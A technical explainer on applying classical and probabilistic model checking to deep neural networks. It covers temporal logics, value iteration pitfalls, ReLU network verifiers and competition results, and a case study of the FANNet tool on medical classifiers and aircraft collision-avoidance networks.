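# Model Checking of Deep Neural Networks, Classical and Probabilistic

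## What a model checker needs and what a neural network provides

Model checking is an automatic way to prove that a system has a stated property. An engineer describes the system as a set of states with steps between them and writes the property in a formal logic. A program called the model checker then examines every possible run of the system. It either confirms the property or returns a counterexample, a run that violates it. *Neural Model Checking* (Giacobbe, Kroening and colleagues, 2024) describes model checking as an expected standard in chip design.

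A deep neural network is a different sort of object. It is a function, assembled from layers of simple arithmetic, whose numerical parameters come from training on data. Nobody writes its rules down, so nobody can check them by reading. A network that misreads a road sign or a medical record can cost a life, and the review *Model checking deep neural networks* (2025) takes that danger as its reason for wanting formal guarantees, although few researchers have so far used model checkers to get them. (The phrase "neural model checking" usually means the reverse, networks that help to verify hardware: Giacobbe and colleagues train a network to serve as a proof certificate for a circuit, and a solver then checks the certificate.)

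### States, steps and properties

A model checker takes as input a transition system, which consists of a set of states with at least one initial state, the allowed steps between states, and labels that record which basic facts hold in each state. A run starts in an initial state and follows allowed steps forever.

A device that sends a message over an unreliable link can be modelled with four states: ready, sending, delivered and lost. From ready, it can only move to sending. From sending, it can move to delivered, to lost, or back to ready after a time-out to try again. The only step from delivered or lost is back to the same state.

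A "never" property for this device is that no run reaches lost. In temporal logic this is G ¬lost, where G means "at all times". The checker starts at ready, finds sending, and from there finds delivered and lost. The property fails, and the counterexample is the path ready, sending, lost. If the designer removes the step from sending to lost, the search finds only ready, sending and delivered, which proves the property for runs of any length.

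An example of an "eventually" property is that every run reaches delivered or lost, written F (delivered ∨ lost), where F means "at some time". No finite piece of a run can refute this, because a later step might still deliver or lose the message. The counterexample has to be a loop, and this system has one, in which it alternates between ready and sending forever. The loop counts even though an engineer may object that no real link times out forever, because the transition system contains no information about how likely each step is.

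### Three ways to search

Explicit model checking stores each state it finds individually in a table. It computes the successors of each new state, skips those already in the table, and stops when it finds no new states. For "eventually" properties, it also looks for cycles. The method is simple, but memory limits it. A system with n binary variables can have 2ⁿ states, so 30 variables allow more than a billion. This growth is called state explosion.

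Symbolic model checking works with whole sets of states, each written as a formula. nuXmv, a well-known academic tool for hardware, works this way. Suppose two bits encode the device's states, with ready as 00, sending as 01, delivered as 10 and lost as 11. The set {delivered, lost} is then the formula "the first bit is 1", and in a system of a hundred bits the same formula would stand for 2⁹⁹ states. The checker also writes the steps as a formula relating the present bits to the next ones, and enlarges the set of reachable states until it stops growing, from {ready} to {ready, sending} to all four. The classic data structure for these formulas is the binary decision diagram, a graph that tests one bit at each node and shares its repeated parts. *Probabilistic Model Checking Taken by Storm* (Volk, Heck and colleagues, 2026) models a children's board game with 22,469 states and 44,954 transitions,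 and a decision diagram of 946 nodes holds all the transitions. But decision diagrams work poorly for complex arithmetic, as Giacobbe and colleagues note, and hardware checkers have largely moved to solvers for propositional logic.

In bounded model checking, the program picks a number of steps k and writes one long formula with a separate copy of the variables for each moment. The formula requires that the first copy be an initial state, that each later copy follow from the one before by an allowed step, and that some copy violate the property. A solver, often an SMT solver, which handles logical formulas with arithmetic, then looks for values that make the formula true. For the sending device and the property "never lost", k = 1 gives no solution, while k = 2 gives the sequence ready, sending, lost. If no solution exists, the property holds for k steps but may still fail at step k + 1,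 unless a further argument shows that checking k steps is enough. Engineers often accept this limit because full verification of even a small circuit module can take days or never finish. CBMC and ESBMC use bounded model checking on C programs.

### Adding probabilities

A Markov chain assigns a fixed probability to each possible step. The probabilities of the steps out of a state sum to one and depend only on that state. Suppose the device in state sending times out and returns to ready with probability 0.5, delivers the message with probability 0.4 and loses it with probability 0.1. The endless loop of time-outs is still a run, but the probability of n time-outs in a row is 0.5ⁿ, which shrinks to zero as n grows, so the "eventually" property that failed before now holds with probability 1.

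What is the probability that the message ever arrives? Write x for the answer from ready and y for the answer from sending. The value at delivered is 1 and the value at lost is 0, so

x = y
y = 0.5·x + 0.4·1 + 0.1·0

Substituting the first equation into the second gives y = 0.5·y + 0.4, so y = 0.8. The message arrives with probability 0.8 and is lost with probability 0.2. The same method works in general. Each state has one unknown, which is 1 at the target, 0 where the target can't be reached, and otherwise the average of its successors' values, weighted by the transition probabilities. A separate graph search is needed to find the states with value 0, because the equation for a state like lost is z = z, which any number solves.

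The same arithmetic handles a standard example in the documentation of Storm, an open-source probabilistic model checker, in which a 13-state chain imitates a six-sided die with a fair coin. The first flip leads to one of two halves of the chain, and only one half can produce a one. Let p be the probability of a one from the start of that half. The next flip has a ½ chance of reaching a state where another flip either produces a one or returns to the start of that half, so p = ½(½p + ½), which gives p = 1/3. The chain enters that half with probability ½, so the overall probability of a one is 1/6, and Storm returns 0.1666666667.

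PCTL (probabilistic computation tree logic) expresses properties of this kind by putting a probability bound around a temporal formula. P<0.25 [F lost] means that the device reaches lost with probability below 0.25, which is true here. P≤0.1 [F≤2 lost] adds a time limit of two steps and is also true, since the only way to lose the message within two steps has probability exactly 0.1. Other operators express that a formula holds at the next step or that one formula holds until another does, and formulas can be nested. Writing P=? in place of a bound turns the formula into a query for the probability itself.

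A Markov decision process (MDP) extends a Markov chain by allowing one or more actions in each state, each with its own probabilities for the next state. For example, the device might have a second channel that never times out and delivers the message with probability 0.7 or loses it with probability 0.3. A policy is a rule that picks the action, and fixing one turns the MDP into an ordinary Markov chain. A trained neural network can serve as the policy. Always using the old channel delivers the message with probability 0.8, always using the new one with 0.7, and switching after a time-out gives a value in between, so the maximum over policies is 0.8 and the minimum is 0.7. A PCTL bound on an MDP must hold for every policy. P<0.25 [F lost] therefore fails, because always using the new channel loses the message with probability 0.3. A query for a probability on an MDP must specify Pmin or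 Pmax, and Storm rejects a plain P=?. PRISM, the other widely used probabilistic checker, also handles Markov chains and MDPs, along with variants such as interval MDPs, which have bounds in place of exact probabilities.

### Value iteration and its stopping rule

Model checking tools mostly avoid solving large MDPs as systems of equations. Linear programming gives the exact answer in polynomial time in theory, but in practice it lags behind value iteration. Hartmanns, Junges and colleagues compared the two approaches on 80 benchmark problems in *The Revised Practitioner's Guide to MDP Model Checking Algorithms*. Storm solved 47 correctly with the linear-programming solver Gurobi and 74 with value iteration.

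Value iteration starts from a guess, 1 at the target and 0 everywhere else, and improves it in rounds. The new value of a state s is

max over actions a of Σ P(s, a, s′) · old value of s′

with min in place of max for the smallest probability. For the sending device with its old channel, the estimate at sending goes 0.4, 0.6, 0.7, 0.75 in every other round, creeping up on 0.8. It never quite arrives, so the program needs a rule for stopping. The usual one is to stop when two successive rounds differ by less than a small tolerance, commonly 10⁻⁶.

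That rule measures how fast the estimate is changing, and an estimate that changes slowly can still be far from the correct value. Haddad and Monmege (2016), in *Interval Iteration Algorithm for MDPs and IMDPs*, point out that the rule gives no guarantee on the final result. Baier, Klein and colleagues, in *Ensuring the Reliability of Your Model Checker*, tested one of Haddad and Monmege's examples with 41 states. The correct answer was 0.5, but PRISM returned about 0.1943 and another checker, MRMC, returned 0.

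Hartmanns and colleagues discuss a chain that shows the mechanism. The start state sits in the middle with n states on either side. Each step moves one state outward with probability ½ and otherwise returns to the start. By symmetry, the chance of finishing at the right-hand end is ½. But the estimate at the start stays at 0 until round n, when it rises to (½)ⁿ. For n = 20 that is about 0.00000095, just under the tolerance, and no other estimate changes in that round. A program that compares absolute differences therefore stops and reports a probability of almost zero. Comparing relative differences delays the stop, but the program can still stop too early.

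The repair by Haddad and Monmege, interval iteration, runs a second sequence downward from 1. The true value always lies between the two, so the program can stop once they are close enough. On the sending device, the two estimates at sending are these:

| Round | From below | From above |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.4 | 0.9 |
| 3 | 0.6 | 0.85 |
| 5 | 0.7 | 0.825 |
| 7 | 0.75 | 0.8125 |

If a policy can cycle forever among a few states, those states can keep each other's values at 1, so the upper sequence never decreases. The algorithm therefore first finds such groups of states and merges them.

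Current tools offer the repair but do not apply it by default. According to PRISM's *Solution methods and options*, ordinary value iteration is the standard setting, with a relative tolerance of 10⁻⁶, and interval iteration is a switch. A limit of 10,000 rounds does turn some very slow cases into an error message instead of a wrong number. Storm's *Releases* show a similar arrangement. Since version 1.5.0 the tool has included optimistic value iteration, which guesses an upper bound from an ordinary run and then tests the guess, but this is the default only when the user switches on "sound" mode. (A method is sound if its positive verdicts are always true of the system they are about.)

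How much this matters depends on the model. In the comparison by Hartmanns and colleagues, ordinary value iteration gave wrong results, meaning a relative error above one in a thousand, on 5 of the 80 problems in Storm and on 7 in mcsta, a second checker. On a harder version of the chain above, with n = 20 and an added choice of action, both tools gave 0.247 and 0.500 for the minimum and maximum, but the correct values are 1/3 and 2/3. A probability from a default run is therefore good evidence on most models, but not a proof. Storm's sound variants made no errors on the 80 problems, and two of them still solved 77 within the time limit, so soundness seems to reduce performance only modestly. mcsta's sound variants did make errors, which the researchers attributed at least partly to a bug. Rounding can also cause errors, and Storm's *Troubleshooting* page recommends exact rational arithmetic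 where the model allows it, though this takes longer to run.

### What a network provides

The commonest network in verification work is the feedforward ReLU network. It takes a vector of numbers x and passes it through layers in order. Each hidden layer multiplies its input by a matrix of weights, adds a vector of biases, and replaces every negative entry with zero. This last operation is the ReLU (rectified linear unit), ReLU(z) = max(0, z). With h₀ = x, the layers compute

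hᵢ = ReLU(Wᵢ hᵢ₋₁ + bᵢ) for i = 1, …, m − 1

and the output is N(x) = Wₘ hₘ₋₁ + bₘ, commonly without a ReLU at the end. The whole network is a composition of these functions. Training fixes the weights and biases, and after that the same input always gives the same output.

A network with one input and two hidden neurons is enough to show the behaviour. Let the neurons compute max(0, x) and max(0, 2x − 2), and let the output be the first minus the second. For x between 0 and 1 the second neuron is zero and the output is x. For x between 1 and 2 the output is x − (2x − 2) = 2 − x. The graph is a tent with its peak at x = 1.

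The usual verification question about such a function is whether N(x) ∈ Y for every input x in a region X, where Y is a set of safe outputs. For an image classifier, X might contain every image that differs from a given photograph by at most a small amount per pixel, and Y the outputs that still rank the original class highest. This property is called local robustness, and adversarial examples violate it.

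One property to check for the tent is that every x in [0, 2] gives an output in [0, 1]. Bounding each neuron separately puts both between 0 and 2, so their difference lies between −2 and 2. This bound is correct but too loose to show whether the property holds. Splitting the input range at x = 1, where the second neuron switches on, gives an output between 0 and 1 on each side, which proves the property. If the safe set were [0, 0.9] instead, x = 1 would be a counterexample. Neural network verifiers, which are built to answer only this type of question, mostly combine bounding and splitting in this way.

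The question does not involve time, so using a model checker requires defining states and steps, and the layers are the obvious way to do so. The inputs in X become the initial states, each layer becomes one step, and the property becomes "the run never ends outside Y". The result is a valid but unusual transition system, because every state is a vector of real numbers and every run ends after m steps.

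## Why trained networks fit model checkers badly

Zohra Sbai's review *Model checking deep neural networks* lists twelve works that apply model checking to networks. Six cover feedforward networks, three cover binarized networks, whose weights and signals can only be +1 or −1, and three cover recurrent networks, which read a sequence item by item and keep a memory of earlier items. Sbai finds the works difficult to compare because they share so few models, specification languages and test problems. She concludes that model checkers are "relatively underutilized" for networks "because of the nature of neural networks". Kwiatkowska and Zhang (2023), in *When to Trust AI*, similarly remark that networks differ greatly from the state-based models of ordinary software. Both remarks leave unclear which feature of networks causes the difficulty.

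Sbai also recommends probabilistic model checking for future work. Her only citation for this is Jawaddi, Johari and Ismail (2022), listed in her references as *A review of microservices autoscaling with formal verification perspective*. Microservices are small programs that together make up a cloud application, and autoscaling means starting and stopping copies of them as demand changes. The recommendation may still be right, but this citation is not evidence for it.

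A more basic difficulty is that probabilistic model checking needs random steps, and a trained feedforward network has none. Sbai describes two ways to use an MDP. The first models training, with weight settings as states and weight updates as actions. This would give probabilities about training runs but little information about the finished network. The second treats the network as a policy, so the randomness is in its environment. The only one of the twelve works that uses an MDP, by Gros and colleagues (2022), takes the second approach, with a network that steers a car in a grid game called Racetrack.

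"The nature of neural networks" could refer to the size of the input space, the absence of loops, the lack of specifications or the arithmetic. The poor fit may also have little to do with the nature of networks, and people may simply have better tools for verifying them.

### Size

A greyscale image of 28 by 28 pixels, with 8 bits per pixel, is an element of {0, …, 255}⁷⁸⁴, in the notation that *Automated Verification of Neural Networks* (Leofante, Narodytska and colleagues, 2018) uses for image classifiers. There are 2⁶²⁷² such images, a number with 1,889 digits, so no explicit model checker could store a state for each one. Even five inputs with a hundred possible values each would produce ten billion initial states.

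But a device with 784 bytes of memory also has 2⁶²⁷² states, and symbolic model checkers can handle circuits of this kind by representing sets of states as formulas. The same method can work for images. Up to 3⁷⁸⁴ images, about 10³⁷⁴, differ from a given photograph by at most one grey level per pixel, and 784 pairs of inequalities describe this set exactly. Adding weights to a network makes the formula for each step longer but adds no states, because weights stay constant during a run.

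Size is not the main obstacle. One model checker made for ReLU networks ran out of time on a network with two inputs and eight hidden neurons, while specialised verifiers have proved local robustness for most test images on classifiers with 3,072 inputs. Size makes it impossible to list the states one by one, but symbolic methods can still work.

### Runs without loops

Sbai gives three reasons why ordinary temporal logics describe networks badly. Random initialisation and the difficulty of learning can make networks behave non-deterministically, neurons and layers are related in complex ways, and networks' behaviour changes as they continue to learn.

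Liu, Song and colleagues (2020), in *Verifying ReLU Neural Networks from a Model Checking Perspective*, distinguish what they call the object level, where the model is a trained network, from the algorithm level, where the model is the learning algorithm, itself a transition system. Random initialisation and continued learning belong to the algorithm level, and neither affects a run of a network with fixed weights. A network that keeps learning after deployment would need a new proof after each update, but the logic could stay the same.

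The complaint about intricate relations has more merit. Ordinary temporal logic builds formulas from yes-or-no facts, which Liu and colleagues consider too coarse for the data processing in a network. A formula can express that a dangerous output never occurs, but it cannot compare one output with another. Adding arithmetic to the logic makes such comparisons possible.

The logic that Liu and colleagues propose is called ReLU Temporal Logic, or ReTL. It keeps the operators "next" and "until", and adds vectors of real numbers, comparisons between them, and the quantifiers "for all" and "there exists". Time here means depth in the network: ○x is the value that x has become after one layer, and ○²x its value after two. The tent network described earlier, which computes max(0, x) − max(0, 2x − 2), has one hidden layer, so its output is ○²x. The claim that inputs between 0 and 2 give outputs between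 0 and 1 becomes

∀x. (0 ≤ x ≤ 2) → (0 ≤ ○²x ≤ 1)

To check the formula, the program first replaces each ○ with the weights, biases and ReLUs of the corresponding layer. It then eliminates the ReLUs by writing a separate system of linear inequalities for each on/off pattern of the neurons. A neuron passes its input through when it is on and outputs zero when it is off.

The tent has two hidden neurons, so it has four patterns. A counterexample with an output above 1 would need an x between 0 and 2. If both neurons are on, x is at least 1 and the output is 2 − x, which is at most 1. If only the first is on, x is at most 1 and the output equals x. If the first is off, x must be 0, so the second is off too and the output is 0. None of the four systems has a solution, and none has one for outputs below 0 either, so the property holds.

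The temporal operators contribute very little to this. In a run of m steps, "always" means "at every layer from 0 to m", and "until" becomes a finite list of cases. They can even cause trouble, because layers have different widths and a comparison between vectors may make sense at one layer but not at the next. Liu and colleagues keep "until" partly so that ReTL includes standard linear temporal logic, and partly for recurrent networks, which have loops. *Qualitative and quantitative model checking against recurrent neural networks* (Liang, Liu and Song, 2024) has since addressed the recurrent case.

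The cost of ReTL comes from the patterns, whose number doubles with every hidden neuron. The full logic also contains the theory of real arithmetic with quantifiers, where decision procedures take doubly exponential time. Liu and colleagues therefore restrict it to formulas whose quantifiers change kind at most once, such as "for all x there exists c". They prove that model checking for this fragment is in EXPSPACE, which means that an amount of memory exponential in the number of hidden neurons is enough. This is an upper bound, so a better algorithm might need less. Formulas with only one kind of quantifier, such as local robustness, need only polynomial memory, because the program can hold one linear system at a time. (The paper calls this case PSPACE-complete, but the argument it gives shows only that polynomial memory suffices.)

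On networks with two inputs and five hidden neurons, the prototype answered single-quantifier queries in 0.7 to 2.1 seconds. A query that mixed quantifiers was much harder. It asked whether the first output has any upper bound at all when both inputs lie between 0 and 1:

| Hidden neurons | Time |
|---|---|
| 3 | 1 second |
| 5 | 46 seconds |
| 7 | 26 minutes |
| 8 | over the one-hour limit |

Every ReLU network is continuous, so its output has an upper bound on such a square, and the answer was known in advance. Liu and colleagues were not trying to compete with solver-based tools, and an optimised version might do much better. Memory use rose only from 102 to 155 megabytes.

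For other kinds of model checker, the absence of loops makes the problem easier. A symbolic search for reachable states finishes after m rounds. A bounded model checker that unrolls m steps covers the whole run, so its verdict is final. But the absence of loops also removes much of the reason to use a model checker, because the algorithms for cycles and endless runs are not needed and the remaining task is to solve one large formula.

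### Properties that nobody can write down

A chip designer can state exactly what an adder should do, but nobody can do the same for a classifier of road signs, because a precise definition of what a stop sign looks like would make the network unnecessary. Cordeiro, Daggitt and colleagues (2025), in *Neural Network Verification is a Programming Language Challenge*, also point out that a property should cover only the inputs the network will receive in operation, but that set usually has no mathematical definition. The usual substitute is a small region around each training example.

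Domain knowledge sometimes lets engineers specify more of what a network must do. The oldest benchmark in the field, ACAS Xu, consists of 45 small networks that advise aircraft on how to turn to avoid a collision. Unlike individual pixels, their five inputs are meaningful physical quantities, such as distance, angle and speed, so the engineers could write requirements about them. One is that the network must not output "clear of conflict" if another aircraft is directly ahead and approaching.

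Text is harder still. Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues (2026), in *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)*, describe the safeNLP benchmark, part of which concerns people asking a chatbot whether it is a robot. Its designers generate rewordings of each question, convert each rewording into a list of 30 numbers, and take the smallest box that contains them all. The task is to prove that a small network classifies every point in the box correctly. The proof does not cover wordings that fall outside the box.

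Poor specifications limit the value of any proof about a network, but they don't explain why people avoid model checkers in particular, because neural network verifiers need a formal property just as much. The verifiers' standard property format, VNN-LIB, was also rather primitive until recently. Cordeiro and colleagues complain that it could refer to only one network at a time and needed a couple of thousand lines for a robustness property that takes one line of mathematics. Version 2.0, which the competition introduced in 2026, has a formal grammar and allows several networks in one property. Temporal logic would have an advantage for properties that unfold over time, but a single pass through a network has no such properties.

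### Arithmetic

Once a property is written, a tool still has to reason about what the layers compute. With real numbers, even a single neuron can take infinitely many values, so the tool cannot list every state. Finite precision makes the number of states finite but still far too large, since a layer of 100 neurons stored as 32-bit numbers has 2³²⁰⁰ possible bit patterns. It also introduces rounding errors, so a proof about real numbers may not hold exactly for the program that runs. Decision diagrams do not help much either, since one neuron in the first layer of an image classifier may add up 784 products. They work much better for binarized networks, where a sum of +1s and −1s is just a count.

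A solver that handles linear inequalities, though, can check an infinite region as easily as a single point, because a ReLU network is a linear function once every neuron is fixed as on or off. The difficulty then depends less on the number of states than on the number of on/off patterns, which can reach 2ⁿ for n hidden neurons.

Deciding whether some input in a given box makes a ReLU network's output satisfy given linear inequalities is NP-complete, so in the worst case there is probably no fast alternative to searching through the on/off patterns. Sbai's review credits the hardness result to a 2017 paper by Katz and colleagues. The problem is in NP because, given the right on/off pattern, linear programming can confirm in polynomial time that a matching input exists.

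Hardness follows because a network can encode 3-SAT, the standard NP-complete problem. In 3-SAT, the task is to find true/false values that satisfy a list of clauses such as "p or not q or r". Let 1 stand for true and 0 for false. The neuron max(0, q − p − r) outputs 1 if the values violate this clause (p and r false, q true) and 0 otherwise. Each clause gets a similar neuron, and the network's first output is 1 minus the sum of these neurons, so it is at least 1 exactly when every clause holds.

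The inputs could still take fractional values such as ½. To prevent this, two more neurons for each variable x compute max(0, x) − max(0, 2x − 1), which is zero at 0 and 1 and positive in between. The second output adds up these values, and the property requires the sum to be at most 0. A formula with v variables and c clauses thus becomes a network with c + 2v hidden neurons.

The competition includes a benchmark called SAT ReLU, with networks of exactly this size. It consists of 50 satisfiable formulas and 50 unsatisfiable ones, with up to 100 variables. The organisers know the right answers in advance, so they can use the benchmark to catch bugs in verifiers.

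NP-completeness means that no method is fast on every network unless P = NP. Bounded model checking of circuits is also NP-complete, so this does not distinguish networks from hardware. Solvers succeed on many circuits because real designs have structure that the solvers can exploit. Trained networks also have structure, but it is numerical. Within a small region of inputs, many neurons are either on for every input or off for every input, and a tool that computes bounds can detect this with little computation.

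### Verifiers built for the job

General-purpose solvers came before specialised verifiers. Leofante and colleagues trace interest in verifying networks to avionics work in the early 2000s, and describe a series of methods, starting in 2010, that encoded networks for SAT, SMT and mixed-integer solvers. These methods were hard to scale to deep networks. Specialised verifiers do better largely because they treat the ReLU as two linear pieces and delay splitting it into cases for as long as they can.

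Suppose a neuron receives a value z that must lie between l and u. If l ≥ 0, the neuron is always on, and if u ≤ 0, it is always off. Only if l < 0 < u is its status uncertain, and in that case the verifier encloses the ReLU between two straight lines:

α·z ≤ max(0, z) ≤ u·(z − l)/(u − l)

The upper line joins the two ends of the graph. The slope α of the lower line can be any number from 0 to 1.

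The tent network shows how much this helps. Proving its range with separate bounds for each neuron took a split. For x between 0 and 2, the first neuron outputs x. The second receives z = 2x − 2, which lies between −2 and 2, so its upper line is (z + 2)/2 = x, and the network's output is at least x − x = 0. The second neuron's lower line with slope α = ½ is z/2 = x − 1, so the network's output is at most x − (x − 1) = 1. This proves the range without a split. With α = 0 or α = 1, the upper bound would have been 2.

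Other cases still need a split. Kwiatkowska and Zhang use a small example network whose first output simplifies to

y = max(0, x₁ + x₂) + 3·max(0, x₁ − x₂)

Suppose both inputs lie between −1 and 1 and the goal is to prove y ≤ 6.5. Each neuron is at most 2, so y ≤ 2 + 3·2 = 8. The upper lines give a tighter bound, y ≤ 2x₁ − x₂ + 4 ≤ 7, but it is still too loose.

The verifier now splits on the first neuron. If the neuron is off, only the second term remains, and its upper line gives y ≤ 6. If the neuron is on, its output is exactly x₁ + x₂, so y ≤ 2.5x₁ − 0.5x₂ + 3, which is again at most 6. This proves the property in two cases instead of the four needed to check every pattern. Splitting on the second neuron first would have left a bound of 7 in one case, so verifiers devote considerable computation to choosing where to split.

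A verifier that keeps splitting until every case is settled is complete, meaning that, given enough time, it never returns "unknown". Incomplete verifiers compute bounds without splitting and scale better. The best-known complete tool, α,β-CROWN, uses gradient ascent to find good slopes α, includes the conditions from each split when computing bounds, and processes many cases at once on a graphics processor.

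α,β-CROWN took first place in VNN-COMP 2026, the latest edition of an annual competition that began in 2020. It had also won the previous year, according to Kaulen, Ladner and colleagues (2025), in *The 6th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2025)*. Second place in 2026 went to Vibecheck, which researchers at Stony Brook University created in two months with the coding agent Claude Code, and third to PyRAT, from the French research institute CEA-List. Thirteen tools received a ranking, up from seven in 2025. A correct proof or counterexample earned 10 points, and a wrong answer cost 150.

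The organisers used 553 networks and 3,618 separate problems. Ladner and colleagues report a very wide range of sizes:

| Benchmark | Task of the network | Parameters | Inputs |
|---|---|---|---|
| LSNC-ReLU | Stabilising a simulated quadrotor | 275 | 6 |
| ACAS Xu | Avoiding aircraft collisions | 13,000 | 5 |
| ViT | Classifying small images with a transformer | 68,000–76,000 | 3,072 |
| CIFAR-100 | Classifying small images | 2.5–3.8 million | 3,072 |
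| cGAN | Generating road images and estimating distance | 0.5–68 million | 5 |
| VGGNet-16 | Classifying photographs | 138 million | 150,528 |

The sizes of the largest networks in the competition overstate what the tools can do, because a network can be included even if the tools can't prove much about it. The input regions are also often tiny. Some of the VGGNet-16 problems change only a single pixel, and in one benchmark a camera moves by about a hundredth of a millimetre.

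Even networks that researchers train to be easy to verify can take a long time to check. Ladner and colleagues report a test of α,β-CROWN on six such image classifiers, with 10,000 robustness problems for each and a limit of 1,000 seconds per problem. About 5% of the problems timed out across all six networks, and 14% timed out on the network with the most timeouts. That network classified 85% of unmodified images correctly, but the tool could certify only 60% as both correct and robust.

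None of the thirteen tools was a general-purpose model checker, but some used ideas behind model checking. NeuralSAT, which placed fourth, has the architecture of an SMT solver. NNV, which placed fifth, computes the set of reachable values layer by layer, much as a symbolic model checker would, but it represents sets as geometric shapes and stops at the last layer. So the best explanation for the neglect of model checkers on single predictions seems to be competition from specialised tools, which could perform so much better because of the networks' loop-free structure and arithmetic.

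Specialised tools have their clearest lead on yes-or-no questions about one pass through a network. A verifier reports "violated" whether one input in the region fails or half of them do. Kwiatkowska and Zhang use the term quantitative verification for computing the proportion of inputs that satisfy a property, which requires counting solutions as well as finding one. When a network acts repeatedly in an environment, the analysis must again handle time and loops. Specialised tools exist for this too, and both NNV and CORA can analyse a network that controls a physical system.

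## A symbolic model checker on small medical classifiers

The most direct way to use a classical model checker on a network is to rewrite the network in the checker's input language. *FANNet* (Naseer, Minhas and colleagues, 2019) does this for the symbolic checker nuXmv, with a small network that distinguishes two types of leukemia. *Scaling Model Checking for DNN Analysis via State-Space Reduction and Input Segmentation* (Naseer, Hasan and Shafique, 2023) presents a faster version, FANNet+, and also tests it on a heart-disease classifier and the ACAS Xu aircraft networks.

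### Translation and noise tolerance

The leukemia data set has 7,129 genetic readings for each of 72 patients. The researchers kept the five most informative readings and trained a network with 20 hidden neurons and two outputs on 38 of the patients. The network has 140 weights (5·20 + 20·2), plus biases, and it classifies 32 of the other 34 patients correctly.

In the nuXmv model, the weights and biases are constants in the formulas for the layers, and the larger output determines the class. Before adding noise, the researchers compare the model's answers with the known diagnoses to catch mistakes in the translation.

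They then test one patient at a time and let the checker add noise to the readings. Each reading xᵢ becomes xᵢ·(1 + eᵢ/100), where eᵢ is any whole number from −N to N. With N = 11, a reading of 200 can take 23 values between 178 and 222. The property is that the output always equals the correct class. If nuXmv finds noise that changes the class, the researchers reduce N and run it again. The first N for which the property holds is the patient's noise tolerance.

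The tent network from earlier, whose output is x up to x = 1 and 2 − x after that, shows how the loop works. Suppose a classifier answers "ill" when this output is at least 0.5, and a patient has x = 0.8. With N = 50, the checker can choose e = −50, which lowers the reading to 0.4 and gives the wrong answer. N = 38 also fails, because 0.8·0.62 = 0.496. With N = 37, the reading stays between 0.504 and 1.096, so the output stays above 0.5 and the answer is still "ill". The tolerance is therefore 37% in whole percentages, or 37.5% exactly.

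For the leukemia network, noise of up to 11% did not change the class of any of the 32 patients. The most fragile cases determine this figure. At 20% noise, nuXmv found a misclassification for 3 patients, and at 40% for 8. The heart-disease network was less robust, with an overall tolerance below 1%. Of its 36 correctly classified test patients, 2% noise could change the class of 5, and 10% noise could change the class of 13.

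The leukemia result covers 23⁵ (about 6.4 million) combinations of noise per patient, but real measurement errors are not limited to whole percentages. A network's output can rise and fall between two neighbouring grid points, as the tent does between 0 and 2. A check of the grid points alone would miss this, but neural network verifiers also cover the values in between.

### How many states

The heart-disease network has 13 inputs, three hidden layers and 622 parameters. Only the four inputs that are continuous measurements receive noise.

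For a network with two inputs, two classes and noise of either 0 or 1 on each input, FANNet's model has an initial state and one state for each pairing of the four noise combinations with the two classes, which makes 1 + 4·2 = 9 states. The hidden layers add none, because the labels do not change until the output appears and the model skips the steps in between. The initial state leads to all eight others, and each of those leads to all eight, because the noise can change at every step. This gives 8 + 64 = 72 transitions.

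In general, n combinations of noise and C classes give 1 + nC states and nC(nC + 1) transitions. Noise of up to N% allows 2N + 1 values per input, so four noisy inputs give n = (2N + 1)⁴. With two classes, the model has 1 + 2(2N + 1)⁴ states. Naseer and colleagues report these average times for patients whose class the noise could not change:

| Noise | Combinations n | States 1 + 2n | Time, FANNet | Time, FANNet+ |
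|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 3⁴ = 81 | 163 | 430 s | 3–4 s |
| 2% | 5⁴ = 625 | 1,251 | 13,770 s | 3–4 s |
| 10% | 21⁴ = 194,481 | 388,963 | 87,800 s | 15 s |

The last model also has about 151 billion transitions. These counts are upper bounds. The network assigns only one class to each combination of noise, so a run can reach at most 1 + n of the states.

A day of computing is a long time for this problem, since an ordinary computer can run the network on all 194,481 combinations, about 113 million multiplications, in about a second. The researchers compared FANNet with exhaustive testing in MATLAB on the leukemia network. Testing was faster, but its time and memory grew more quickly as the noise range widened. The test program stored every combination in a matrix before it started, which probably explains much of the memory use. Enumeration becomes impractical with many noisy inputs or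 a finer grid, but the medical experiments did not reach that point.

### From 388,963 states to three

FANNet+ treats the noise as a symbol and merges all output states that have the same class label. Only three states remain, the initial state and one for each class, with six transitions. The limits on the noise move out of the model and into the property, which becomes

G (class is correct) ∨ F ¬(noise is within its limits)

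In words, either the class is always correct or the noise exceeds its limits at some time.

Merging states only because their labels match is not safe in general. In the message-sending device from earlier, "ready" and "sending" could share the label "pending", but only "sending" can lead directly to "lost". The paper states its merging rule as a conjecture. The merge is safe in the paper's model because every state has the same successors.

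Every two-class network has the same three-state diagram, which includes a step from the initial state to the wrong class. A run can take that step only if some noise within the limits makes the wrong output the larger one. An SMT solver has to decide whether such noise exists, which is the same local robustness query that neural network verifiers answer. Because this query still contains the whole network, the drop from 388,963 states to three is a poor measure of how much easier the problem has become.

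It is also unclear what kind of search the original FANNet used. In 2019, Naseer and colleagues described nuXmv as an SMT-based symbolic model checker and chose it partly because solver-based checkers can handle more variables than those based on decision diagrams. Their published 2023 paper describes FANNet as explicit-state model checking, although its introduction also calls the method SAT-based.

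The times do not fit an explicit search very well, which should slow down roughly in proportion to the number of states. Between 2% and 10% noise, the number of states grows 311-fold but the time only about sixfold. "Explicit" may therefore mean that the model listed the noise options one by one, while nuXmv still searched symbolically. In that case, the speed-up would come from a better encoding for the same kind of solver. The maximum reported speed-up, a factor of 8,000, seems to come from the leukemia network, where the time fell from about 2.4 hours to less than a second.

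The extra speed helped with a second use of the tool, collecting many counterexamples to look for patterns. After each counterexample, the researchers add it to the property as an exception and run the checker again. In five minutes on the heart-disease network, FANNet found between 15 and 117 counterexamples, depending on the noise range, and FANNet+ found between 100 and 2,181.

On the leukemia network, noise mostly caused the rarer type to be misclassified as the more common one, which made up about 70% of the training data. The heart-disease network, whose data were split 55 to 45, showed a weaker bias. Imbalanced training data is a plausible cause, but two networks are little evidence.

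Patterns in a sample can also mislead. The 2019 study found no counterexamples with positive noise on the fifth gene, but the larger sample from FANNet+ contained a few. A single query to the checker for any misclassification with e₅ > 0 could have shown whether such counterexamples existed.

### The aircraft networks

Each ACAS Xu network has 13,305 parameters and 300 hidden neurons. It gives a score to each of five advisories, and the advisory with the lowest score is the one it recommends. The researchers checked four properties on all 45 networks:

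1. If the other aircraft is far away and much slower, the score for "clear of conflict" is at most 1,500.
2. In the same situation, "clear of conflict" does not have the highest score, which would make it the worst option.
3. If the other aircraft is close, directly ahead and approaching, the network does not recommend "clear of conflict".
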